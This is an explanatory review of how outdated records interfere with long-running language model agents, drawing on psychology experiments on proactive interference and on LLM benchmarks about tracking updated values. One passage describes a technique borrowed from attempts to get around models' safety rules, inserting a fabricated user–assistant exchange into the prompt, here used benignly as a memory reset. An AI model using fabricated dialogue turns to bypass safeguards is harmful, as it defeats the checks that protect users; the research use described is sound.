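# Stale memories interfering with new tasks in long-running language model agents

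## What a long-running agent remembers and how a memory goes stale

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In an agent, the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output returns to the model as more text. This repeats until the job ends. Such agents now work for the same customer or on the same code for weeks at a time, and many keep notes so that they can start a new task with information from earlier ones.

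A stale memory is a record that was correct or useful when the agent wrote it but no longer is for the current task. It can mislead the agent even when the correct record is stored beside it. Psychologists have studied a related problem in people for more than a century, under names such as proactive interference (earlier learning makes later learning harder to recall) and cue overload (a reminder works less well as more memories become linked to it).

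Take a software agent that releases new versions of a company's billing service. To release a version, or deploy it, the agent copies the program to a server, the machine that answers customers' requests. The company has moved the service three times this year, and the agent's notes now include these four:

| Written in | Note |
|---|---|
| January | The billing service deploys to alder. |
| April | The billing service deploys to birch. |
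| July | The billing service deploys to cedar. |
| October | The billing service deploys to dogwood. |

In November, someone asks the agent to release a bug fix. Dogwood is the right answer. The other three notes accurately describe the past, but the agent would be wrong to follow them now.

### Weights, context window and memory store

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's memory into its weights, its context window and external storage, and the word "dogwood" could be in any of the three.

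The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold the model's general knowledge, such as English grammar, what a server is, and how to write a deployment script. They freeze when training ends, so they hold nothing about later events. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Remember* that memory inside a model is harder to inspect and edit than memory outside it, which also makes the weights a poor place to keep a server name.

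The context window is the text a model can read at one time, including its instructions, the recent history of the task and any notes the software has added. The largest windows hold millions of tokens (word fragments), but filling them takes a lot of computation, and Liang and colleagues report that models tend to neglect material in the middle. Coding and research agents also produce more history than a window can hold, a problem that *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls "context explosion". The window is also temporary. Each session of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts with a new one, according to the company's documentation.

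The memory store holds records outside the context window, and the agent fetches a few when it needs them. The store can be as simple as a folder of text files, which is how Claude Code keeps its own notes. Each session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and the model opens the other files as needed. OpenAI's *Memories* documentation describes a setting in Codex, a rival coding agent, that inserts memories from past conversations into future sessions.

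### The memory cycle

The agent writes a record, the store keeps it, a search retrieves it, the model reads it in the context window, and the agent acts. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, shows this loop in a commercial product. The software automatically adds an instruction for the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress as it works, with the warning that "Your context window might be reset at any moment".

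Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent receives an input $x_t$, here the request to release the bug fix. The retrieval function $\mathcal{R}$ fetches matching records from the store $M_t$. The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, chooses an action $a_t$ given its goals $g_t$. The update function $\mathcal{U}$ then builds the next version of the store from the old one, the input, the action, the environment's feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$.

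The action appears in both equations, which causes much of the trouble. Suppose the agent picks the April note and deploys to birch. The old machine still has power, so the command succeeds, and the agent writes "Released billing to birch, no errors". The newest record in the store now supports using the wrong server. Trusting the latest note would have worked an hour earlier, but now it would make things worse. Du warns that a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

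Other researchers divide the cycle into more or fewer stages. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists ten, ending with forgetting, auditing and rollback. Of the 435 works it coded, 269 covered retrieval and 200 covered writing to memory, and it describes this forward part of the cycle as crowded.

### What a relevance score measures

Retrieval comes in two main kinds. Lexical retrieval fetches records by the words they share with the query. The usual formula, BM25, scores a record $D$ against a query $Q$ made up of words $q_1, q_2, \ldots$:

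$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(q_i,D)$ is the number of times the word $q_i$ occurs in the record $D$, and $\text{IDF}$ gives more weight to words that few records contain. The parameter $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and $b$ sets the penalty for records whose length $|D|$ exceeds the average, $\text{avgdl}$.

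Dense retrieval finds records by meaning. One neural network converts each record into a list of numbers, a second converts the query, and the search returns the records whose numbers are closest to the query's. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) used 768 numbers per text and measured closeness by the dot product (the two lists multiplied entry by entry, then summed). In the paper's example, a dense search can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the "villain Sauron", which a word-matching search has difficulty finding.

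Either way, the software normally passes on only the $k$ highest-scoring records, which is called top-k retrieval. Karpukhin and colleagues searched 21 million passages with $k$ typically between 20 and 100. Agent memories often use a smaller $k$. For example, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) allowed six records in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*.

BM25 gives all four billing notes the same score for the query "Where does the billing service deploy?" because they have the same length and contain the same query words the same number of times. If $k$ is three, which note drops out depends only on storage order, and it may be dogwood. If $k$ is six, all four go to the model. Dense retrieval would not produce an exact tie, but the scores would be close because the notes differ by only one word. Neither calculation includes a term for whether a note is still true.

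The formulas are meant to measure what a text is about, so this is not a defect in them. Karpukhin and colleagues tested their method on a copy of Wikipedia from a single day in December 2018 and counted a success whenever one of the top passages contained the answer. The copy had only one version of each article, so the test did not involve deciding which version to trust. An agent's store accumulates multiple versions, and *MoM* (2026) rightly separates selecting the relevant record from determining which value holds.

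In one small test, similarity scores were poor at distinguishing a note that contradicts an old one from a note that restates it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared 98 pairs of statements, with cases such as a service moving from port 8000 to port 8080 in mind. Contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original, and restatements 0.800. The gap is tiny and the sample small, but contradictions scored closer to the original than restatements did, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. Even at the best cut-off, a third of the pairs that the score marked as restatements were something else. Yadav develops a memory product built on a different principle and so may have an interest in this result, but the argument about small edits does not depend on the product.

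Deng and Sinchaisri found that when searches had the participants' names but ignored whether a fact was still current, 78% to 80% of queries brought an outdated value into the prompt. The benchmark deliberately revises 80% of its facts, so an ordinary store would return outdated values less often. *PACMI* (2026) notes that old records remain useful for questions about the past, so deleting everything outdated would not be safe. For example, an engineer tracing a fault from May will want to know that billing ran on birch.

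### Four ways a record becomes harmful

*Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the target memory, which should guide the present decision, from a competing memory, which is relevant to the same query but inappropriate for the current situation. Memories become competing in different ways, and a fix for one often does nothing for another.

A memory goes stale most simply when the world changes and the agent records the change but leaves the old record in place, as happened with the alder, birch and cedar notes. The store contains enough information to sort this out, but only if something recognises the four notes as answers to the same question. Deng and Sinchaisri found that this recognition is the hard part. If the software fails to link a revision to its predecessor, both stay active, and if it links two records that do not belong together, it can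 retire a value that is still correct. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that nobody has accessed for a long time, but that will not help much here, because the birch note turns up in the search at every release.

When a memory expires silently, the store contains no newer record that contradicts it. Suppose the operations staff move billing from dogwood to a new machine, elm, and nobody tells the agent. The October note is now false, but it is still the newest note in the store. Du describes the same hazard in agents that call outside software, where stored instructions stop working after the interface changes. In other cases, the agent receives indirect evidence that a memory is out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models notice when a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without mentioning it. For example, if dogwood stood in Frankfurt, a message saying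 that the company has closed its Frankfurt data centre would invalidate the October note.

A record can also be true but belong to another task. The same agent looks after a reporting service, which deploys to maple, and the note about maple shares most of its words with the notes about billing. Removing outdated values doesn't fix this problem. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, a store that had retired every outdated value still put a fact about a different person with the same first name into 145 of 1,200 prompts.

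Finally, some notes were wrong when written. For example, a network fault interrupts one release, and the agent writes "dogwood rejects billing releases, use cedar". Du explains that this sort of note survives because the agent then avoids dogwood and never collects the evidence that would overturn the note. The note is not strictly stale, since it was never correct, and *MemGuard* (2026) classes a one-time writing error separately from a failure to update, but it still competes with the target memory.

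### Forgetting is a different failure

An agent has forgotten something when the record of it is missing, or is present but has no effect on what the agent does. In Du's example of a missing record, an agent is told never to call the production database directly. The agent repeatedly summarizes its history to save space, and by the third summary the instruction is gone. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes records that are present but unused. It calls this "behavioral state decay", in which an agent finds a requirement early in a task and still has it in the context window, but violates it later while fixing something else.

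The table places each failure at the step where it enters the cycle.

| Failure | In the deployment example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced record | The agent saves the dogwood note and leaves birch active | Storing |
| Silently expired record | Staff move billing to elm and no note follows | Outside the cycle, while the record sits in the store |
| Record from another task | A search about billing brings back maple | Retrieving |
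| Record wrong when written | A network fault turns into "dogwood rejects billing releases" | Writing |
| Missing record (forgetting) | The agent never notes the October move, a summary drops it, or the search leaves it out | Writing, storing or retrieving |
| Unused record (forgetting) | The dogwood note is in the window and has no effect on the command | Reading |

People usually notice the problem much later, when the agent acts and a release fails or, worse, succeeds on the wrong machine. By then, it looks the same whether the agent ignored a record or followed a competing one. In one set of trials in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system had put the latest value in front of the agent in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. The count alone does not show whether the agent overlooked the value in the other 25 or followed something else in the prompt. The error categories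 in *MemTrace* (2026) do not make this distinction either. If all the necessary evidence reached the model and the answer was still wrong, the case is classed as a "response error", whether or not an old value was also there.

An experiment can separate forgetting from interference. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. In one version, the current answer came with three unrelated statements. In the other, an obsolete answer replaced one of those three. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B, and all 50 new errors gave the obsolete value. These are small models, and the obsolete answers often agreed with common knowledge while the current ones did not (the updated author of *The Marriage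 of Figaro* was Thomas Kyd), so we can infer little about the strongest agents from the size of the drop. But the same test can be run on other agents by replacing the old record with an unrelated one and changing nothing else. If the error goes away, the old record was interfering with an answer the agent had not forgotten.

Stale memory is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, an older machine learning term for when training on new material changes a network's weights so much that the network loses abilities it had before. Liang and colleagues count catastrophic forgetting among the risks of keeping a model up to date by retraining. Recovering a lost ability takes more training or an older copy of the weights. The billing agent that deploys to birch, by contrast, has the same weights in November as it had in January. Its problem is in a text file, and someone could fix it by deleting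 three lines.

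## What experiments on people found about old memories blocking new ones

Psychologists can control what people learn, in which order, and what reminder they get at the test, but they can't delete specific items from a person's memory.

The earliest experiment on interference tested action more than recall. In 1893 John Bergström timed people as they sorted a deck of 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card. He then changed the positions of the piles and had people sort the reshuffled deck. MacLeod reports in *Interference theory*, a history of the field, that the second sort took much longer and that people often went back to the old arrangement. When the second deck had different pictures, the slowdown almost vanished, so fatigue could not explain it.

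Bergström had measured proactive interference, but until the 1950s researchers paid far more attention to its opposite, retroactive interference, in which later learning gets in the way of earlier learning.

### Two partners for one word

Many studies of both effects use word pairs. People learn a list of pairs such as house–rent, then a second list that gives each first word a new partner, such as house–lease. At the test they see "house". Asking for "lease" measures proactive interference, and asking for "rent" measures retroactive interference. Psychologists call this design A-B, A-C.

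The second list also contains control pairs such as table–cook, whose first word is new. People have just as much to learn, but each of these cues has only one answer. The unrelated statements served as the control in Poikarayil and colleagues' test of Qwen models. *Buildup and release from proactive interference* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) reviews eight decades of research and reports that people typically recall the new partner less often when the cue already had an old one. The effect also appears when the pairs consist of smells and pictures.

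John McGeoch argued in 1942 that the old word comes to mind and blocks the new one. In support of this, extra practice on the first list lowers recall of the second, and extra practice on the second raises it. Benton Underwood argued in 1945 that people remember both words but lose track of which came last. That would explain why proactive interference is often absent right after the second list and appears as the delay grows. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different fixes in an agent. Dating every note would show the agent which came last, but it would not stop a well-practised old answer from coming up first.

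Counting only the old words that people give by mistake would understate the harm. In 1940 Melton and Irwin found that the more people practised a second list, the worse they recalled the first, but the fewer second-list words they gave by mistake. They concluded that learning a new pair also weakens the old one, and they called this unlearning.

If they were right, new learning should harm old memories more than old memories harm new learning, at least at first. Experiments in the 1940s found this, though the effect was weak in one of them. The advantage of the newer list does not last. MacLeod describes a 1948 experiment by Underwood in which people recalled the second list better than the first after five hours but both equally well after two days, because recall of the second list had fallen while recall of the first had held steady.

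### Forgetting that looked like decay

Early experiments suggested that people forget most of a newly learned list within a day. Underwood doubted this, and in 1957 he gathered published experiments that tested people 24 hours after they learned a list. He plotted their recall against the number of lists they had learned earlier in the laboratory. People who had learned many earlier lists forgot about 75% in a day, compared with about 25% for those who had learned none. Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, a teaching page, says recall in his plot fell from 70–80% after a single list to about 20% after twenty earlier ones.

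The usual estimates of forgetting were therefore perhaps three times too high. The most famous came from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested himself in the 1880s after memorising very many lists. Underwood compared separate experiments, which differed in more than the number of lists. But he and Greenberg had already seen a steep decline within a single experiment in 1950, so differences between laboratories are unlikely to explain the curve.

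The same mistake occurred with memories only seconds old. In the Brown-Peterson task, a person sees three consonants, counts backwards to prevent rehearsal, and then tries to recall them. In the Petersons' 1959 experiment, recall fell from almost perfect after 3 seconds to below 10% after 18, which looked like a memory fading with time. Keppel and Underwood looked at the first few trials separately in 1962. At the longer delays, people recalled 99% on the first trial, when there were no earlier items to interfere, and 58% by the third, according to Loftus and Patterson (1975), in *Components of Short-Term Proactive Interference*. The Petersons had missed this drop because they averaged all their trials together.

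Loftus and Patterson tested whether people store later items poorly or store them but have trouble finding them. They gave 256 students sets of three words, with three sets in a row from one category, such as metals or kitchen utensils. After each set the students read digits aloud for 15 seconds, and on a random half of the trials they then tried to recall the words. Recall on those trials fell from .88 for the first set to .70 for the second and .61 for the third. At the end of the session, the experimenters unexpectedly asked for every word the students could remember. For words from the untested trials, recall was .30 for first and second sets and .28 for third sets. So the students had stored the third set about as well as the first, but had trouble finding it when tested right after the digits.

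Storage does suffer somewhat in other experiments. Kliegl and Bäuml describe work in which people's pupils, whose size is a rough gauge of attention, shrank from one list to the next, and brain rhythms linked to inattention grew stronger. An agent's memory store has no counterpart to this part of the human effect, because a text file holds the fourth note as exactly as the first. Only the difficulty of finding and choosing the right memory could carry over to agents.

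### How many memories one cue can serve

Watkins and Watkins proposed in 1975 that recall declines over trials in the Brown-Peterson task because the same cue applies to more and more words, which they called cue overload. A person who has just seen three fruits uses "fruit" to recall them, but by the third trial "fruit" applies to nine words and works less well.

*Tests of the generality of the cue-overload principle* (Margaret Gardiner, 1983) shows that this idea explains several findings about recall. People recall a smaller share of a longer list, but they do better if the list divides into categories, each with its own name as a cue. Surprisingly, showing people some of the words from a list just before the test makes them recall fewer of the others, because the extra showing adds to the load on the cue.

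Gardiner also found weaknesses in the principle, which does not specify how quickly a cue becomes less effective or which cue a person will use. Someone in the Brown-Peterson task could search for "the last three words", a cue that would never become overloaded. Since recall falls, the explanation requires assuming that people don't use this cue, and reasoning backwards from the result in this way can explain nearly anything. In Gardiner's own experiments, the principle held when she varied how many words a cue covered but failed when she varied how typical the words were of their category.

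John Anderson measured the same kind of crowding by speed. In 1974 he had people learn sentences that each put a person in a place, with some people and places appearing in several sentences. The more sentences shared a person or place, the longer people took to confirm that they had learned a given one. He called this the fan effect, after the links that fan out from a shared idea. His computer model of human thought, ACT-R, expresses it in a formula:

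$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

$S_{ji}$ is how strongly cue $j$ brings up fact $i$, $\text{fan}_j$ is the number of facts linked to the cue, and $S$ is the strength the cue would have if it were linked to only one fact. The model adds up the strengths from all the cues, each multiplied by the cue's share of attention, and adds a bonus for facts the person has used recently or often. Retrieval time grows exponentially as this total falls.

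Suppose a person had to remember the billing service's servers, with $S$ set at 2 and the cue "billing" receiving half of the attention. All else being equal, the model gives:

| Servers linked to "billing" | Strength of each link | Retrieval time compared with one server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.0 times |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 0.61 | 2.0 times |
| 8 | −0.08 | 2.8 times |

Adding a second server reduces the strength by 0.69, but adding a fifth reduces it by only 0.22. The reduction is the same for every server, including dogwood, so the current server is recalled first only if its bonus for recent use is larger than the others'. Cedar would also have a large bonus for a person who had spent months deploying to it.

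The amount of extra material matters less than what it is about. In 1920 Edward Robinson had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three minutes on a second task. Studying more four-digit numbers clearly lowered their recall of the first set. Multiplying numbers, studying consonants or poetry, and reading prose had much less effect. Unrelated material can still interfere, though. MacLeod cites a 1964 experiment by McGovern in which learning a second list of entirely different pairs was worse than learning no second list.

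### What brings the memory back

If an overloaded cue causes the interference, a new cue should remove it. Wickens, Born and Allen showed in 1963 that recall in the Brown-Peterson task recovers when the material changes, an effect called release from proactive interference. Later experiments usually switch to a new category on the fourth trial. Kane and Engle (2000), in *Working-Memory Capacity, Proactive Interference, and Divided Attention*, found the same effect with lists of ten words. After three lists from one category, such as animals, participants received a fourth from another, such as occupations. Recall rose by about two words, nearly to its level on the first list. Bigger changes help more. In a study by Wickens and colleagues, switching from fruits to professions improved recall more than switching from fruits to vegetables.

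Changing the material may not reduce interference by itself. In 1972 John Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle gave people three sets of outdoor games and then a set of indoor games, a change that is easy to miss. Interference eased only for people who were told about the switch, whether before studying the fourth set or at the test. Being told at the test could not have affected how people stored the words, so the cue must have helped them retrieve them. An agent might likewise get better results by changing its query without changing its records.

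Other kinds of separation also help. In one experiment, a 45-second pause before the fourth item reduced the interference considerably, and a two-minute pause reduced it slightly more. In another, people recalled a list better if they had learned the earlier one in a different place, inside a box with flashing red and green lights. Even imagining their childhood home during the interval reduced the interference, though it didn't eliminate it.

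Switching categories frequently can cancel the benefit of switching. In *Overcoming the Negative Consequences of Interference From Recognition Memory Testing*, Malmberg and colleagues (2012) had 88 students study 150 words from two categories and then pick the studied word from each of 150 pairs. Accuracy fell as the test went on. When the test covered one category for 75 trials and then moved to the other, accuracy recovered by about 10%, though not to its starting level. When the category changed every five trials, there was no measurable recovery. This was a recognition test, so the result may not apply to recall, but it suggests that an agent that alternates between billing and reporting all day may not benefit from the switches.

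### Setting old memories aside

People can also reduce interference when someone tells them which memories no longer matter. Block (1971), in *Effects of Instructions to Forget in Short-Term Memory*, showed 24 people two sets of three consonants and had them read digits aloud after each set. Sometimes a signal just before the second set meant they could forget the first. The table gives the percentage of the second set they recalled.

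| Condition | Sets sound alike | Sets sound different |
|---|---|---|
| Either set might be tested | 58.4 | 79.5 |
| Signal to forget the first set | 74.6 | 87.9 |
| No first set | 84.4 | 84.4 |

The signal removed all of the interference between sets that sounded different, but only part of it between sets that sounded alike. Its timing also seems to matter. When people were told to forget the second set after seeing it, their recall of the first set did not improve. It stayed between 45% and 46%, compared with 76% for people who had seen only one set. This result is less certain because two other experiments from the period found a modest benefit from such a late signal, though a third did not.

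In a second experiment, Block gave 20 people sequences of 12 words and sometimes told them to forget the first six. That instruction raised their recall of the last six from 41% to 58%, almost the 60% they reached when there were no earlier words. At the end, Block showed them the early words mixed with new ones. They recognised the early words about equally well whether they had been told to forget them or had tried to keep them. The instruction had apparently separated the two groups of words in memory without erasing either. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be to mark the birch note as retired and leave it in the store.

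This separation is easy to undo. Kane and Engle cite experiments in which an instruction to forget earlier words no longer helped once people saw some of those words again before the final test. An agent's search function could have the same effect by bringing the retired note back into the context window.

Testing people between lists also reduces interference. In experiments that Kliegl and Bäuml review, people studied five lists and, after each of the first four, either recalled it, studied it again or did arithmetic. Those who had recalled the earlier lists remembered the fifth best and mistakenly gave fewer words from earlier lists. In some experiments, the interference disappeared. Researchers disagree about why. Recalling a list may help people separate it from the next one, refresh their attention, or lead them to study better.

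When people have only a few current values to remember, old values may hardly build up. Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009) had people remember several letters or patterns, each in its own position on a screen, and replaced them up to 20 times. People made an update faster when it returned an item to a position it had held before, so some trace of the old link between item and position must have survived. But recall of the final values did not get worse with more updates. People seem to remove most of an old link when they replace it, and Underwood's participants, who learned one list after another, had no reason to do this. Of the findings on people, this one best matches the deployment notes, and it gives reason to doubt that three old server names would interfere much with a person's memory of the current one.

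Resisting interference takes effort, and some people are better at it than others. Kane and Engle tested 192 students from the top and bottom quarters on a measure of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. Over three lists of words from the same category, low-capacity students lost a larger share of their recall than high-capacity students. Other students from both groups tapped a difficult finger sequence throughout. The difference disappeared in these students because the high-capacity students did worse when tapping, while the low-capacity students did about as badly as those who didn't tap. The tapping recordings were unreliable, so the low-capacity students may have protected their recall by tapping carelessly, but a second experiment with better equipment gave the same pattern. In both experiments, students who failed to recall a word usually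 left it out, and almost nobody recalled one from the wrong list.

### When the old memory helps

An earlier memory can improve recall of a later one if the person notices the change and remembers noticing it. Wahlheim and Jacoby tested this in 2013 with two lists of word pairs. While studying the second list, people pointed out any pair whose second word had changed and tried to name the old word. At the test, they tried to recall the new word and reported whether another had come to mind. When people had noticed a change and remembered it at the test, they recalled the new word more often than they recalled words from control pairs. When they had missed the change, or had noticed it and then forgotten it, the old word interfered as usual.

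The usual explanation is that noticing the change creates a single memory of both words and their order. Later studies found similar benefits for remembering changes in fictional politicians' positions and corrections to fake news. Brain-imaging work by Chanales and colleagues suggests that people have to combine the old word with the new one during the second list, not just think of the old one. On this evidence, a note such as "Billing moved from cedar to dogwood in October" should be safer than separate notes for cedar and dogwood, even though it mentions the wrong server.

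Experience also helps. When people went through the A-B, A-C procedure a second time with new words, they recalled more of the correct words and gave fewer old ones. They also spent more time studying the pairs that had changed.

### Seven predictions for agents

The human findings lead to seven predictions about how often an agent gives or acts on the right record. Each comparison should keep the total amount of text the same.

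1. More competitors mean worse recall of the latest item. As old values for the same question replace unrelated records, the agent should give the current value less often. If accuracy stays flat, the prediction is wrong.

2. Similarity harms more than quantity. Ten extra records about where billing deploys should cost more accuracy than ten, or even twenty, about other matters. The prediction fails if the damage depends only on how many records there are.

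3. A change of cue or a clear boundary brings relief. Accuracy should recover when the query contains a detail that only the current record matches, or when a visible break separates old records from new ones. It fails if neither helps.

4. The decline levels off. Kane and Engle write that interference in people "builds and asymptotes rapidly", so accuracy should drop over the first few competitors and then settle well above zero. This is the least certain of the seven, because Underwood's curve kept falling over many lists and the ACT-R formula has no floor. It fails if each doubling of the competitors keeps lowering accuracy until almost nothing is left.

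5. An instruction to forget helps. Telling the agent to disregard the old value, just before the new one arrives, should raise accuracy on the new one. It fails if the agent does no better than it does with a neutral sentence in the same place.

6. In immediate tests, new learning harms old more than old harms new. Right after a series of updates, an agent should lose more accuracy on the first value than on the last, with each measured against a control that has no competitors. The opposite result would refute the prediction.

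7. Retrieving some items makes their competitors harder to reach. In people, recalling part of a category can make the rest harder to recall later, an effect known as retrieval-induced forgetting. After an agent has repeatedly retrieved some of the records that match a cue, it should find the others less often than comparable records under a cue it has not used. It fails if the two groups remain equally easy to find.

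## Old values displacing the current one inside the context window

The context window is the simplest place to look for interference. If all four billing notes are in the prompt, no search can leave out dogwood, and the model only has to report the last note. Experimenters have tried this with hundreds of old values instead of three.

### 46 categories and up to 400 values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the psychologists' word-pair experiments for language models. They used 46 categories, such as visual art, tools and landforms, with a supply of 400 words for each. The prompt listed the categories to track, followed by a long stream of entries such as "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Braque", in random order except that no category appeared twice in a row. It ended with a request for the current value of every category, which was always its last one in the stream.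 The number of values per category ranged from 3 in the easiest version to 400 in the hardest, which had 18,400 entries in total.

The models had between 0.6 billion and more than 600 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and all were available by May 2025. Their accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of values doubled, a pattern called log-linear decline:

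$$A(n)\approx a-b\log_2 n$$

Here $A(n)$ is the percentage of correct answers when each category has received $n$ values, $a$ is the starting level, and $b$ is the number of points lost per doubling. Accuracy therefore falls about as much between 10 and 20 values as between 100 and 200. The project's leaderboard page, *PI-LLM Attention Benchmark*, gives an example in which GPT-4.1 scores 100% at 2 updates, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400. These figures, which may only be illustrative, imply a loss of about 7 points per doubling up to 12 updates and about 11 after that.

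Accuracy did not level off well above zero in these models, contrary to Prediction 4. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates, but all except one of the medium-sized models had reached 0%. The comparison with people is rough, though, because Wang and Sun took the human plateau from Oberauer and Vockenberg, whose participants tracked a few letters or patterns. A person who had to track 46 categories might also do very badly.

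When all the updates to one category came together in a block, accuracy instead stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped suddenly to nearly zero. Larger models in the same family had a higher threshold. A company that tested its agent just below the threshold would see no sign of the drop. The dataset page, *pi-llm* by giantfish-fly, reports strong interference in this version with prompts of only 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context window.

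When there were few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the current one. As the number of updates grew, the errors came from further back, often from the beginning, and a growing share were words that had never appeared in the prompt.

Longer values also reduced accuracy. With 20 updates per category, joining ten words into a single value pushed every model below 40%. Wang and Sun take this as evidence that models have one limited capacity for resisting interference, which more updates, more categories and longer values all use up. But a long string is also harder to copy exactly, and they would have needed to test long values without competing values to rule out that explanation.

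### Separating old values from sheer length

A longer stream contains more old values but also more text, and length alone makes models less reliable. *Context Rot*, a report by Chroma, which sells a database for AI retrieval, found this effect in 18 models, even on simple tasks.

Wang and Sun therefore ran a version in which the prompt length stayed the same. Every prompt gave all 46 categories either 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of categories in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% when the question covered two categories, despite more than a hundred old values for each, and less than 5% when it covered all 46. Prompt length and the number of old values per category can't explain the difference, because only the number of answers the model had to produce at once changed.

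A better control keeps the question the same and removes the old values. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on lists of variables and values in which one variable changed several times, and on lists of the same length in which it didn't. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect without the changes and got worse as they accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 gave an old value of the right variable. GPT-4o and two models with about 70 billion parameters could handle more changes, but they still made mistakes with 64 old values. They answered every matching prompt without old values correctly, which confirms prediction 1 for these models. Accuracy fell further when the prompts were also longer.

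Facts can interfere with recall of a target without contradicting it. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J, an early open model, ten facts such as "Paul has a guitar". After some more text, the model had to complete a sentence about what Paul has. Ten more facts about the same people, such as "Paul is a physicist", lowered recall more than ten facts about other people did, and much more than nonsense of about the same length. Cue overload predicts this, since "Paul" is now a cue for two facts.

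Compressing a model can increase interference. Many companies cut the cost of running open models by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested three small models on a single attribute that kept changing, such as a person's mood or occupation. After 64 values, compression lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.0% to 68.3%. The model's average across all the tests fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%, so someone choosing a model by its average score would miss the problem. Compression did not cause this loss when the values were numbers, such as temperatures or page counts.

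### Instructions to forget and a simulated question

In Block's experiments, a signal to forget the first set of letters removed much or all of that set's interference with the second. Wang and Sun tried several written equivalents late in the stream, for example when 120 updates remained. They told the model to forget all previous updates to a category, told it to pay close attention to what followed, announced that a new session was starting, or asked it to work out which part of the text mattered.

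None of these helped much. The instruction to forget raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. When only some categories received the instruction, errors in those categories clustered around where it appeared. Models often gave the value just before it, so the instruction seems to have directed them to an old value.

This is evidence against prediction 5, but the prediction called for the instruction to come immediately before the new value. In Wang and Sun's test, 120 updates across 46 categories still followed the instruction, so each category had two or three values to come on average, and all but the last of these were also wrong answers. Wang and Sun also did not try a neutral sentence in the same place.

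Labelling a particular old value as outdated worked better. Guo and colleagues wrote dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning, then mentions an old preference again shortly before the question. They compared this unlabelled mention with one that called the value "an earlier choice" and no longer current, and with neutral text that left the value out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

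| Mention near the question | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Old value, no label | 12.3 | 79.7 |
| Old value, labelled as no longer current | 62.5 | 98.5 |
| Neutral text instead | 62.3 | 95.0 |

For Qwen, the label only undid the damage from repeating the old value. Some of the damage in the first row may not be interference, because a person who mentions an old preference again might have gone back to it.

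Even a labelled old value can mislead a model if it appears close to the question. When Guo and colleagues moved the same labelled mention from 20 or more messages before the question to no more than 8, Qwen's rate of answering with the old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never answered with the old value in either position. Qwen's result resembles what happens to people who see words again after being told to forget them. It suggests that an agent with a weak model should keep outdated notes away from the end of its prompt.

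Newer models still have difficulty with requests to forget. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a complete history that included such requests, then asked questions in a new session. They scored 26.8% and 53.6% on forgetting, respectively. The test is stricter than prediction 5, which only requires better recall of the new value. Block's participants would have struggled with it too, since they could still recognise the words they had been told to forget.

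Wang and Sun had more success with a trick borrowed from attempts to get around models' safety rules. With 120 updates to go, they inserted a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current value of every category, the assistant replies with made-up answers, and the user says that new pairs are coming and asks for the most current values. The remaining updates follow in that second user message. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. Every model they tried improved, though accuracy still fell as updates accumulated.

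The trick resembles testing people between lists, which reduces interference. Of the explanations psychologists have offered for that effect, only the idea that tests separate the lists more clearly could apply here, because the experimenters wrote both the question and the answers, so the model recalled nothing.

Another, simpler explanation is that the last message asks about the pairs that come after it, so the earlier ones are arguably no longer part of the question. Either way, the result supports the half of prediction 3 about boundaries, but the boundary has to be built into the conversation. The sentence announcing a new session had much the same meaning and barely helped. The reset also has a drawback, since it sets aside everything that came before, including facts the agent may still need.

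### The first value against the last

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked models for the first value in each category as well as the last, which allows a test of prediction 6. They also used 46 categories, with 3 to 300 values in each, and gave the models the same sequences for both questions. Of the 54 models they tried, 39 completed every level.

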